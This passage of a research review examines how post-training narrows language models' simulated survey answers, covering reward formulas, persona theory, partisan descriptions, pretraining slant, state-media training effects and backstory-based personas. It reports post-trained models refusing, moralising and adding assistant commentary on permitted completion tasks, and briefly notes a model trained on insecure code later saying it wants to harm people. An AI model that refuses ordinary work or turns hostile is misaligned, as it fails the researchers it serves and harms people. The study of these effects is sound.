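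If both answers have the same reward, the split stays at 60–40, so the narrowing depends on what the reward favours. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that the formula never reduces an answer's probability to zero, but with β at 0.1 and "yes" favoured, "no" would come up only about three times in 100,000. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to the goal of maximising average reward, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model only limits it.

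The reward may also favour common answers over equally good ones. Skobelev and colleagues cite research in which annotators preferred replies with a high probability under a base model, even when the alternatives were equally correct. If this preference adds β ln π₀(x) to the reward, the formula squares the original probabilities before rescaling them, so a 60–40 split becomes 69–31.

Hu and colleagues describe the contrast in terms of the direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Pretraining uses the divergence from the human distribution to the model, and preference training uses the divergence from the model to its target. If 60 per cent of people say yes, a model that always says yes has an infinite divergence in the first direction but only 0.51 in the second. In both directions, though, the divergence is zero only when the distributions match exactly. When a question has a handful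 of options and the model can represent any split between them, the direction alone needn't narrow the answers, and the rewards have to move the target first.

The narrowing can be extreme. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it chose 42 in 78 per cent of cases. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52 per cent. When they told it to give one answer 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, it gave the first every time. On some of these tasks, the model's probabilities were so lopsided that restoring a 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

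GPT-4o answered 100 Pew questions as 100 different personas, and the total variation distance between its combined answers and the real ones was 0.46. Asking it once for the percentages instead gave a distance of 0.22. In a smaller set of repeated runs, 57 per cent of persona-question pairs produced the same answer all 50 times. Real people are fairly consistent too, but each persona had only six traits, which fit many people who disagree with each other. Shuffling the options and rewording the question between calls reduced the persona method's error by 21 per cent.

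Lost diversity can't be the full explanation, though. In Hu and colleagues' mediation analysis, it hurt post-trained models less than other changes helped them.

### Approval and behaviour

Shapira and colleagues use the same formula to explain why post-trained models mispredict games. People who rate replies tend to reward cooperation, fairness and good manners. They give little reward to bluffing and retaliation, so training makes the model predict these less often, however common they are in real bargaining. On this account, when most people do something that raters dislike, the model can rank the wrong response as most likely instead of just exaggerating the majority. The accuracy check on Psych-201 supports this, since sharpening alone would not have changed the most likely response.

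The account assumes that the training data reward approved opinions and behaviour. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined a related question by tracking the opinions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models expressed during post-training. They asked 550 questions on contested topics at each checkpoint and used GPT-4o to classify the replies as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised finetuning changed these stances quickly. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on WildChat, the neutral share of its replies on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, and this share was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written requests and replies, made it 15 points more supportive. Each change was towards the most common stance in the training data, as about 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were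 neutral and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions.

Preference tuning usually changed the stances less. The preferred and rejected replies in two popular datasets mostly took the same side and differed in length, tone or style. On climate change, however, two of the three training methods raised support by 20 and 27 points, so Bhatia and colleagues understate some of the changes when they call them minimal.

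The researchers then built pairs of replies that took opposite sides. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, strongly amplified a stance the model already leaned towards but only partly established the opposite one. An older method that includes the pull towards the starting model barely changed anything until they weakened that pull, as the formula predicts.

A model may pick up much of its preference for approved answers by imitating assistant-written replies, before any reward is involved. The reward formula doesn't describe that step. These questions also asked for the model's own view, which could change without making the model worse at simulating other people's views.

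### An assistant playing a person

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a base model as something like an author who can write many characters. Post-training develops one of them, the Assistant, and users then mostly talk to that character. The three Anthropic researchers don't claim the idea as their own and are unsure how much of a model's behaviour it explains.

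Part of their evidence comes from training on narrow tasks. A model trained to write insecure code may later say that it wants to harm people, which makes more sense if training shifts the character towards the sort of person who would sabotage code than if it teaches isolated habits. Other evidence comes from inside the models. Lu and colleagues found the "Assistant Axis", a direction in models' internal activity that separates assistant-like characters from others. It also exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Pushing a post-trained model's activity away from the assistant end can make the model stop describing itself as an AI. Marks and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence may be biased, because features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those that post-training creates.

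Grief-Albert and colleagues apply the idea to surveys. When a researcher asks a post-trained model to answer as a Republican, the model may give the Assistant's impression of a Republican, so that the same character plays every simulated respondent. This would explain the repetitive answers and the exaggerated differences between groups. It would also explain why the same models estimate percentages well, since a helpful assistant gives factual answers to factual questions.

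### Dislikes, favourite colours and cargo shorts

Lyman and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on both the approval and the Assistant accounts. They gave 450 prompts to each of 12 models, in six matched pairs from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Mixtral families, for a total of 5,400 completions. For example, a prompt might begin "I am a gay person. I dislike straight people" and end with the speaker being asked for an opinion on straight people, followed by "I reply:". Other prompts covered gender, race, religion, party and favourite colour, and the stated attitude was like, dislike or neither.

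The base models always got this unfinished text alone. The post-trained models got it in three forms: alone, with a request to complete the sentence, and with a request to do so "without editorializing or responding as an AI assistant". GPT-4o then coded the replies, and it agreed with three human coders about as much as they agreed with each other. The last two rows of the table use the longest instruction for the post-trained models.

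| Behaviour | Base (per cent) | Post-trained (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 2 | up to about 20 |
| Moralises | about 1 | about 40 with the unfinished text alone |
| Comments as an AI assistant | under 1 | about 67, or almost 25 with the longest instruction |
| Gives an opinion that fits the stated attitude | nearly 80 | about 60 |
| Says something negative about the group | about 33 | about 9 |

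A third of the prompts stated a dislike, so a faithful simulation should reply negatively about a third of the time. The post-trained models gave replies that were at all negative to only about a quarter of the prompts that stated a dislike. Base and post-trained models behaved much more alike when the prompt stated a liking, and the post-trained models were slightly more consistent when it stated a neutral attitude. One instruction greatly reduced the assistant commentary, but refusals became more common and seemed to take its place.

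As a control, the researchers repeated all the prompts but asked for an opinion on cargo shorts. The differences between the base and post-trained models shrank, and the gap in negativity was no longer significant. The post-trained models were slightly more likely than the base models to give an opinion and to keep it consistent with the prompt. They could therefore answer in character, and fell furthest behind the base models when a prompt stated a dislike of a group of people.

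This fits the approval account, except for one result. Some of the largest gaps in how often the models gave an opinion came from prompts about favourite colours, while prompts about political parties produced almost no gap. The approval account would predict the opposite, since raters presumably object more to contempt for Democrats than to contempt for people who like orange. A cautious assistant might avoid judging any unfamiliar category of people, which would produce this pattern, but that explanation was made to fit the result.

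The experiment measured whether models did the task and did not compare their answers with human ones. Refusal rates also depend heavily on the request. When Lyman and colleagues asked the same models for four words describing each party's supporters, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the replies were refusals.

### Has post-training simply damaged the model?

Post-trained models do better than base models on one-shot games, lotteries and most estimates of survey percentages. We would expect them to do worse at nearly everything if post-training changed the answers mainly by overwriting what the model had learned. Shapira and colleagues take the selective gains in their own results as evidence that the knowledge survives and that post-training changes which behaviour the model expresses.

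A narrower kind of damage is more plausible. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) distinguish between two uses of examples in a prompt. Examples can bring out a skill the model already has, such as answering science questions, or give it new information, such as how a particular person tends to answer. The second use requires the model to change its expectations to fit that information, an ability they call in-context steerability.

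Researchers compared base and instruction-tuned models from three families on general skills and on tasks that required adapting to new information. On general skills, instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. On the adaptation tasks, it lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7, two of which involved predicting which chatbot reply somebody would prefer. Most of the remaining comparisons in both sets showed no significant change.

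This fits the results from repeated games, where base models did better only from the second round on. Sorensen and colleagues suggest, among other possible causes, that instruction tuning gives models expectations too strong for the examples to shift, but they did not test this.

### Which training step causes the change?

Jang and colleagues gave the successive checkpoints of an OLMo 2 model five tasks like the 70–30 one, in which the model had to give answers in stated proportions. The average TVD from those proportions was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after finetuning, 0.411 after preference tuning and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Finetuning accounts for about 41 per cent of the total increase, preference tuning 44 and reinforcement learning 15. The base model was already inaccurate, and each stage of post-training increased the error.

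Two further checks suggest that learning to follow instructions causes the change, rather than extra training in general. A Qwen2.5 base model had an average TVD of 0.203. A version trained on trillions more tokens, mostly without instructions, had 0.168, while the instruction-tuned version had 0.540. The researchers also calculated the difference between the base and tuned models' weights and added different amounts of it to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the TVD rose from 0.198 with none of the difference to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 125 per cent.

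Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the three post-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They had each checkpoint write 16 replies to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The Think version lost 62 per cent of the base model's variety at finetuning and very little afterwards. The Instruct version lost 38 per cent of that variety at finetuning, 23 per cent at preference tuning and 5 per cent at reinforcement learning. Both ended with just over a third of the base model's variety.

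Instruct lost less variety than Think, which the researchers attribute to the training data. Think's finetuning examples came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range. But Instruct was trained from the finetuned Think model, so its smaller loss partly reflects variety it regained, and comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the data. On a set of prompts about values and contested topics, Think lost 78 per cent of its variety, and removing its written reasoning did not restore it.

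Some of the variety lost on mathematics and programming tasks consisted of wrong answers, so losing that part did no harm, but the same can't be said of opinion surveys, which have no wrong answers.

The third version, trained with reinforcement learning but without finetuning or preference tuning, kept 93 per cent of the variety. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always narrow a model's replies much. One possible reason is that this version's rewards had little to do with most of the tasks. Its stories beat the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97 per cent for Think and Instruct, so its writing had apparently changed little.

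Models thus lose diversity in at least two ways. Finetuning uses the same penalty as pretraining, so it should reproduce the variety of its training text, but that text often contains only one reply per request, written in the style of a few models. Preference tuning then favours some of the remaining replies over others. Neither of these experiments used human survey answers, so they don't show where models lose accuracy about people.

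### Post-training that keeps the variety

If the finetuning data are the problem, more varied data should help. Sorensen and colleagues collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including individuals' survey answers, random draws from known distributions, and sets of interchangeable texts of the same kind. Each training example has a description followed by answers from the same person or process in random order, and only the answers count toward the training loss. The model has only the description when it predicts the first answer, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits, then adjusting its later predictions to the earlier answers.

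The table shows how well three versions of each model predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, which was not in the training data. Each prompt included some of that person's other answers. Each cell gives the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better), followed by the accuracy.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.50, 42.1% | 4.10, 40.4% | 1.36, 42.6% |
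| Qwen3-14B | 1.74, 41.1% | 4.35, 40.6% | 1.48, 44.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.57, 41.6% | 1.76, 39.4% | 1.42, 41.7% |

Instruction tuning more than doubled the penalty for Gemma and Qwen but lowered accuracy by less than two points, so most of the harm on this task came from misplaced confidence rather than wrong answers. Spectrum tuning produced a lower penalty than the base model in 14 of 15 comparisons on multiple-choice tasks and tied in the other. Accuracy improved in 3 of the comparisons, fell in 2 and tied in 10.

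Some of this improvement probably comes from training on human answers, which helps even when the training isn't designed to preserve variety. The resulting model also takes descriptions and examples as input and is not a chat assistant. This result shows that post-training need not make a model worse at predicting people, but not that developers could keep the same variety in a product like ChatGPT.

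Other researchers change the reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the model's current probability of producing it, so the reward for an answer shrinks as the answer becomes more common. The model then gives answers in proportion to their original rewards. This protects rare answers but doesn't preserve human percentages. Two equally rewarded answers would end up at 50–50 even if the base model had them at 60–40. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model brings the split back part of the way. Karouzos and colleagues list several similar proposals, including rewards for variety and limits on how far entropy may fall. For survey research, variety isn't a sufficient test of these methods, because a model can give many different answers in the wrong proportions.

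### Telling the explanations apart

Adjusting the temperature can help distinguish sharpening from a change of opinion. Suppose a base model gives yes 60% and no 40%. If tuning squares these probabilities and rescales them to 69–31, a temperature of 2 restores the original split exactly. But if tuning changes the split to 17–83, no temperature can make yes the more likely answer again, because flattening only brings the two answers closer to equal. After researchers correct each model with its own temperature, fitted on other questions, any error beyond the base model's own can't be due to uniform sharpening. Meister and colleagues' results for GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B suggest that this correction helps some models more than others.

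Exaggerated group differences are weaker evidence for the Assistant account than they seem, because sharpening can produce them too. Suppose 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another say yes. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities gives 69 and 31 per cent, so the gap grows from 20 points to 38, close to the doubling that Grief-Albert and colleagues found. But if the true figures are 90 and 70 per cent, the same calculation gives 99 and 84, and the gap shrinks to about 14 points. An assistant that exaggerates stereotypes should widen the gap in both cases. Researchers could check this with existing data by comparing questions on which two groups have the same majority answer with questions on which they don't.

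To test the approval account, researchers would need to ask people both what they do and what they think people should do. If the account is right, post-trained models' errors should lean towards the second set of answers and be largest where the two sets differ most. On questions like the one about cargo shorts, where people don't much care which answer someone gives, the errors should have no consistent direction.

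The most direct test of the Assistant account is to change only the character, not the model's training. Researchers could push a post-trained model away from the Assistant end of the axis while it answers a survey. If its answers became more varied and closer to the human percentages, the Assistant character was narrowing them. If it stopped sounding like an assistant but kept giving the same answers, something else would have to be causing the narrowing. Grief-Albert and colleagues also suggest checking whether different simulated people rely on the same internal features, and at which training step the variety disappears.

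## Which attitudes and stereotypes come from the pretraining text?

A base model learns its attitudes entirely from the text its developers collected, so its simulated respondents share that text's slant. Experiments confirm that training a model on particular added documents shifts its attitudes toward those in the documents. What a base model learns about a group may still be unreliable, because people outside the group write much of the text about it. Post-training removes some of the hostility that real respondents express, and it can make simulated members of a group too similar.

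### Prejudices people hold and stereotypes about them

A faithful simulator would reproduce respondents' prejudices about other people without stereotyping the respondents themselves. Suppose simulated Republicans call Democrats lazy. If real Republicans say this just as often, the answer is unpleasant but accurate, and a researcher studying hostility between the parties needs it. But if every simulated Republican, when asked about his own life, says he owns a gun and goes to church on Sundays, the model has stereotyped the respondents, because plenty of real Republicans do neither.

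A model learns both a group's attitudes and stereotypes about the group from pretraining text, because the text mixes what members write with what outsiders write about them. In a made-up case, 30 per cent of the members of a small church oppose vaccination, but 70 per cent of the members who appear in outsiders' articles, novels and jokes do. If outsiders wrote a quarter of the text that the model uses to simulate a member, the simulated figure is 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 70 = 40 per cent. If they wrote three quarters of it, the figure is 60 per cent. The error should be largest for small groups and for people who seldom write online.

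The wording of a prompt probably affects whose views a base model reproduces. Sentences that begin "I am a member of this church" come mostly from members, apart from fiction and parody, while a description of what its members believe is more likely to come from a journalist or a critic. This is a reason to give a base model a first-person description instead of asking it what a group thinks.

### Four words for each party

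The most direct test of stereotypes in matched pairs began as a survey by Rothschild and colleagues (2019), who asked Americans for four words that typically describe Republican Party supporters and four that typically describe Democratic Party supporters. Some participants named personality traits, and others named policies or social groups.

Argyle and colleagues repeated the task with GPT-3, giving it a first-person description of each participant. Then 2,873 people rated 7,675 lists without being told which ones GPT-3 had written. The raters thought people had written 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's. They called 38.6 per cent of the human lists extreme, and 39.9 per cent of GPT-3's. They correctly guessed the writer's own party for 59.5 per cent of the human lists and 52.2 per cent of the simulated ones, with 33 per cent expected by chance. GPT-3's descriptions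 were about as extreme as people's, but depended a little less on the party of the supposed writer.

Lyman and colleagues gave the task to the six matched pairs from their experiment on likes and dislikes. They created a persona for each of the 1,322 human participants from that person's ideology, party, socio-economic status, age and gender. Each model took on every persona and described both parties, which required 31,728 requests. The base models got sentences such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican", followed by the start of a numbered list. The post-trained models got the same facts in the second person, with an instruction to reply with only four words.

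Most of the base models gave four words and then kept writing. The larger Llama 3 usually went on to describe the other party. Four of the post-trained models stopped after four words, but Mixtral added a sentence of explanation to each word. The smaller Gemma 2 model mostly gave a single word, both before and after post-training, so the researchers dropped that pair. GPT-4o extracted and rated the first four words of each reply from the other ten models, and it rated the human lists the same way.

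| What GPT-4o rated | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Too negative | Too positive |
| Extreme words | Closer to people | Less extreme than base models, and further from people |
| References to social groups | Too many | Fewer, and closer to people |
| How easily the list gives away the writer's party | Not easily enough | Closer to people in four of five pairs |
| Gap between the parties | Harsher about Republicans, as people were | Much smaller gap |

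Post-training therefore corrected the base models' excess negativity but went too far. It improved the simulation by making the models rely less on social groups and write better as supporters of a particular party. People used more negative and extreme words about Republicans than about Democrats, and so did the base models. This gap matters most to a political scientist, and it was much smaller in the post-trained models' lists.

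The age of the human survey weakens the comparison, particularly for the base models. Rothschild and colleagues published the survey in 2019, and the models came out in 2023 and 2024, after several more years of angry writing about politics. Some of the base models' extra negativity may accurately reflect that later period. GPT-3, whose training text ended in 2019, came closer to the human lists on extremity, although human raters scored that study and GPT-4o scored this one. Asking a new human sample the same question would show how much of the extra negativity remains.

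The prompts differed in grammatical person as well as in the instruction to stop after four words. A model told "You are a strong Republican" may draw on descriptions of Republicans, while a model continuing "I am a strong Republican" may draw more on text written by them. This could be part of why the post-trained models simulated more recognisable partisans.

### Whose opinions did the older models resemble?

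*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) covered a much wider range of attitudes than descriptions of the other party. It introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 Pew questions with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues used first-token probabilities to test nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, four of them base models, initially without a persona. The score is 1 minus the Wasserstein distance as a share of its maximum, so 1 is a perfect match. The table compares OpenAI's largest base model in the study with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences.

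| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The study became known for the change in ranking. Base models were closest to moderates and people with low incomes, while OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to liberal, educated and well-paid Americans. But the base model in the table was closer to every group, including liberals. (The two are not a matched pair, because OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a later base model.)

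The post-trained model, text-davinci-003, matched every group poorly because it typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single answer. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99 per cent, which is more unanimous than any large group of real Democrats. When Santurkar and colleagues replaced each political group's real answers with a distribution concentrated on that group's most popular answer, the model matched liberals and moderates on contentious topics.

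As the census study showed, the base models may resemble poorer and more moderate people only because those groups' answers are spread evenly. The opposite artefact could affect text-davinci-003, since a model that always picks one answer scores best with groups that mostly agree on that answer.

A second possible cause is the people who rated the model's replies. The raters OpenAI described in an earlier paper were mostly young people with degrees, and almost none were over 65. This fits the groups the model resembled, but OpenAI has not published who rated replies for its commercial models. AI21's post-trained model still resembled the same groups as the base models, so post-training does not always make a model prefer liberal answers. Even OpenAI's more liberal models gave answers closer to those of conservatives on religion. All nine models were a poor match for some groups, including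 widowed people and those over 65.

Later research traces at least part of the liberal lean to pretraining. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify samples of documents from six training datasets by political leaning. In Olmo 3's main pretraining data, 3.84 per cent of the documents leaned left and 2.17 per cent leaned right, so about 64 per cent of the partisan documents were left-leaning. Partisan documents were rarer in its supervised finetuning data, but 86 per cent of them leaned left. The true imbalance may be greater, because the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones.

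The researchers also gave the models 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as one about free childcare. Each model answered each statement 2,160 times, in 72 versions of the prompt. The Olmo 3 base model already leaned the same way as its post-trained versions, though less consistently. Across eight policy areas, the correlation between the stance of a model's training documents and the stance of its answers averaged 0.88.

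This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four pretraining datasets are so similar (their average correlation with each other is 0.96) that a model's answers would probably correlate strongly with a dataset it had never seen. Ceron and colleagues accept that they have not shown causation. They also had no survey answers to compare with, so they cannot show that a left-leaning stance is an error. If most people want free childcare, a faithful model's answers should favor it too.

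### What happens when researchers change the text?

Researchers can test whether pretraining text causes a model's attitudes by continuing its pretraining on chosen documents and asking it the same questions before and after. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) reports such a test on two small early models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, using six collections of partisan news and social media posts. The models' answers to a political questionnaire shifted with the text. The questionnaire has a social scale and an economic scale, each running from −10 to 10. On the social scale, social media posts moved RoBERTa by an average of 1.60 points and news moved it by 0.64. On the economic scale, the averages were 0.61 points for social media posts and 0.90 for news.

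The researchers suggest that newspapers report more on the economy, while people online argue more about social issues. If so, the kind of text a developer collects affects which attitudes a model picks up, even when the text's political balance is the same. A model trained mostly on forums might learn much more about people's opinions on abortion than about their opinions on interest rates.

In *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) adapted language models to particular online news, television or radio content and compared the results with American surveys on COVID-19 and consumer confidence. The adapted models predicted the survey answers of people who used those media, and were more accurate for people who followed them closely.

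People choose media they already agree with, so these results don't show that the broadcasts shaped their opinions, though this hardly matters for simulation. A retired farmer who never posts online may still listen to the radio every morning, and a transcript of the programme could supply some of the information the model lacks about him. But the method represents listeners through text that other people produced, so it should work less well for listeners who disagree with the presenter.

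The most thorough recent experiment concerns government-written text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese, in separate runs on three sets of Chinese documents: news articles that followed government scripts, other articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a random sample of Chinese web text. After each run, they applied standard post-training in English.

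All three sets made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to China's government, but the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model nearly 80 per cent of the time. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, while the model trained on scripted news answered no and cited the "people's democracy". The comparison with unscripted articles on the same events shows that the effect did not come only from training on Chinese text about China.

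Waight and colleagues found that 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a large public collection of web text used as training data, share long passages with state-coordinated media. The figure rises to as much as 24 per cent among documents that mention certain leaders or institutions. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would not remove most of the material.

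The experiment tested how models describe a government, not how they answer as Chinese citizens. But it reveals a problem with treating pretraining text as a record of many people's opinions, because thousands of copies of one script look like thousands of authors who agree. The language of the questionnaire matters too. When Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English, human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. Some of that difference may reflect what ordinary Chinese speakers write, but a researcher who translates a survey should expect the translation to change a model's answers.

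### Text from another time

Pretraining text also mixes attitudes from different years. Suppose support for a policy rose steadily from 40 to 70 per cent over twenty years, and the training text is spread evenly over that period. A perfect predictor with no sign of the date would put support at about 55 per cent, 15 points too low for a survey held at the end. Putting the year in the prompt should help, but only if the model has learned how opinion changed. Even with the election year in the prompt, GPT-3's prediction of Trump's vote share moved in the wrong direction between 2016 and 2020.

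*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* reports some direct evidence from its experiment on partisan text. Models trained on text from after Trump's election ended up further from the political centre than models trained on text from before it. This makes it more plausible that newer training text contributed to the harsh party descriptions in recent base models.

A stronger test excludes modern text altogether. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several models whose pretraining text ends between 1875 and 1930. It measures prediction in bits per byte, the average number of binary digits needed to encode each byte of text using the model, so lower is better. The base version of Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model, scores 1.138 on text from before its cut-off and 1.605 on later text, which is 41 per cent higher. The instruction-tuned version is worse on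 both, at 1.320 and 1.870. Instruction tuning also worsened prediction of period text in two of the other three comparisons and barely changed it in the third.

These figures show that the models fit their own period better than later ones, but the figures measure language in general, not attitudes. A less expensive approach is to fine-tune a modern model on old text. According to *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), text produced this way fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from authentic historical writing. The paper tentatively concludes that reliable simulation may require pretraining on period prose. The result is also a reason for survey researchers not to rely on another language model to judge whether simulated answers sound right.

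Even a model trained on text from 1913 would not represent everyone alive then. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that surviving text over-represents people who could write and had connections to institutions, and that choices about what to preserve and digitise can add to this bias. A farm labourer's views may survive mainly in the words of his employer or a visiting reformer, so reliance on outsiders' descriptions is an even bigger problem than in modern text. Researchers also cannot check the model's answers by surveying people from the period. *Chronologic* (2026) is a benchmark designed for this problem, since teachers and historians have had no easy way to tell an accurate answer about the past from a caricature.

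Talkie could still help researchers test how much the period of the training text affects a model's attitudes, because its developers also released a model with the same architecture and training budget but trained on modern web text. National opinion polls began in the 1930s, soon after Talkie's text ends, so researchers could give both models the questions from those early polls and compare each model's answers with the real ones.

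### Flattening and caricature

The common criticism that language models flatten groups covers two different errors. A model can make different groups too similar to each other, or it can make the members of each group too similar to one another. The available evidence suggests that base models are more prone to the first error and post-trained models to the second.

Suppose 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another group of equal size say yes to a question. The overall split is 50–50, and group membership explains only 4 per cent of the variance in the answers. A model that gives 55 and 45 per cent, or 100 and 0 per cent, also gets the overall split right, but membership explains 1 per cent of the variance in the first case and all of it in the second.

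In the three matched pairs that answered economic questions, the base models made the milder error of shrinking the differences between groups. The party descriptions also suggest that base models understate group differences. Readers found it harder to identify a writer's party from GPT-3's lists than from human ones, and Lyman and colleagues found the same for newer base models.

Most of the evidence for caricature comes from post-trained models. In the same three pairs, the post-trained models roughly doubled the differences between groups. The four post-trained models that Chen and colleagues tested greatly exaggerated how much politics affects confidence in banks. Santurkar and colleagues use the word "caricatures" for text-davinci-003, also post-trained, because it gave the most common liberal answer instead of reflecting the range of liberal opinion. However, a larger difference between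 groups is a caricature only if it exceeds the human difference, and on the party descriptions, making partisans more recognisable brought most post-trained models closer to people.

Persona prompts did not remove these problems in OpinionQA. The researchers described 22 groups to the models in three ways, as an earlier survey answer, as a short biography or as an instruction to pretend, and kept whichever worked best for each question. On 500 contentious questions, most of the base and post-trained models moved closer to the group they were asked to represent. But they usually improved by a similar amount for every group, so the groups they had represented worst were still the worst represented. Because the researchers chose the best prompt by looking at the human answers, anyone running a new survey should expect a smaller improvement.

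These models are old, and a leading assistant has since produced much more accurate percentages when given better personas. But a model can be accurate on average and still caricature groups, as the example with two groups shows. A test for caricature has to compare both the spread of answers within each group and the distance between groups with the same figures for people.

### Should a simulated respondent be prejudiced?

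Lyman and colleagues explain why social scientists may want the content that developers try to remove. Somebody studying prejudice needs simulated respondents who express it as often as real people do. Suppose a charity wants to test a message meant to reduce hostility to immigrants. If a post-trained model expresses almost no hostility to begin with, the message will seem to have no effect, even if it would work well on the public. Researchers could also wrongly conclude from a simulated survey that a prejudice has disappeared, when only the model has stopped expressing it.

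Safety training can also remove accurate information. Lyman and colleagues quote a warning from a safety benchmark that even correct statistics about racial differences in unemployment can be controversial, and that models should be cautious with data about disadvantaged groups. This caution is reasonable for a public chatbot, but it could distort a simulation of what people know and believe about unemployment.

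One argument against reproducing stereotypes is that it can harm the people described. A model can produce many insults and false generalisations, and a simulated survey can make them look like data. If a company or ministry surveys simulated members of a minority instead of real ones, a stereotype may influence decisions about people who had no chance to correct it. Santurkar and colleagues also warn that matching human opinion is not always desirable, since it would include matching racist views, and that models able to adopt any group's opinions could reinforce echo chambers.

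Much of this conflict goes away when researchers separate the prejudices respondents hold from the stereotypes about them. Researchers have no reason to want a simulated Muslim or Republican who is more stereotypical than real ones, because that would be both inaccurate and unfair to the people being simulated. The conflict remains only when real respondents do hold the prejudice. A researcher can then reduce the harm by keeping the raw output out of public products and by reporting it as evidence about the people who hold the prejudice, never about its targets.

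Even so, the research case doesn't justify using a base model's hostility without checking it against human data. In the party descriptions, the base models were more negative than the Americans they were meant to represent, so a study based on them would have overstated how much partisans dislike each other. The post-trained models would have understated it. Lyman and colleagues recommend collecting at least a small human sample when the aim is to reproduce a distribution of attitudes. This matters more than usual for prejudice, because a wrong estimate can make respondents look worse than they are or hide the harm they do.

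## Can a base model stand in for a particular person or group?

Since 2024, Berkeley researchers have built a series of simulations on the idea that a long first-person life story is better than a short persona prompt at getting a base model to respond like a particular kind of person. In several tests, using these stories brought the responses of simulated groups closer to those of real ones, most clearly in games between political partisans. There is much less evidence that a story helps a model predict what one real person will say or do.

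### How Anthology creates its respondents

Anthology, the first of these methods, comes from *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave OpenAI's base model davinci-002 an open question asking someone to describe themselves, where they grew up and what matters to them. They sampled about 10,000 answers at a temperature of 1. In one, a person in their sixties remembers growing up poor in the backwoods, with Kool-Aid and powdered milk for breakfast. The researchers kept the question simple because academic wording tends to produce highly educated narrators. Instruction-tuned models gave short, vague and evasive answers.

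The next step is to estimate each narrator's demographic traits. GPT-4o extracts age, income and education if the story mentions them. For each of the remaining traits, a Llama 3 model generates 40 answers to a demographic question placed after the story. If 36 of the answers are "female", the estimated probability that the narrator is a woman is 0.9.

The researchers then match stories to the people who took the real survey. The weight of a match between respondent h and story v is the product of the probabilities that the narrator has each of the respondent's traits:

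$$w(h,v)=\prod_{l} P(\text{narrator } v \text{ has } h\text{'s value of trait } l).$$

Suppose there are two stories and two traits.

| Probability that the narrator is | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| A woman | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Ruth, a respondent aged 70, has a weight of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 with story A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 with story B. Joan, aged 55, has 0.36 with A and 0.25 with B. Greedy matching gives each respondent the best story available, so both women get A. One-to-one matching uses each story at most once and maximises the total weight. Giving A to Ruth and B to Joan totals 0.79, against 0.46 for the reverse, so Joan gets B. Greedy matching fits people's traits better, but if many respondents share a story, the sample contains fewer distinct people than it seems to.

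Finally, the model that takes the survey gets the story and the matched respondent's real traits, then answers the survey questions one at a time, with its earlier answers kept in the prompt. The researchers reverse the answer scale at random, so that a preference for option A doesn't always favour the same end of the scale.

### Do life stories beat short personas?

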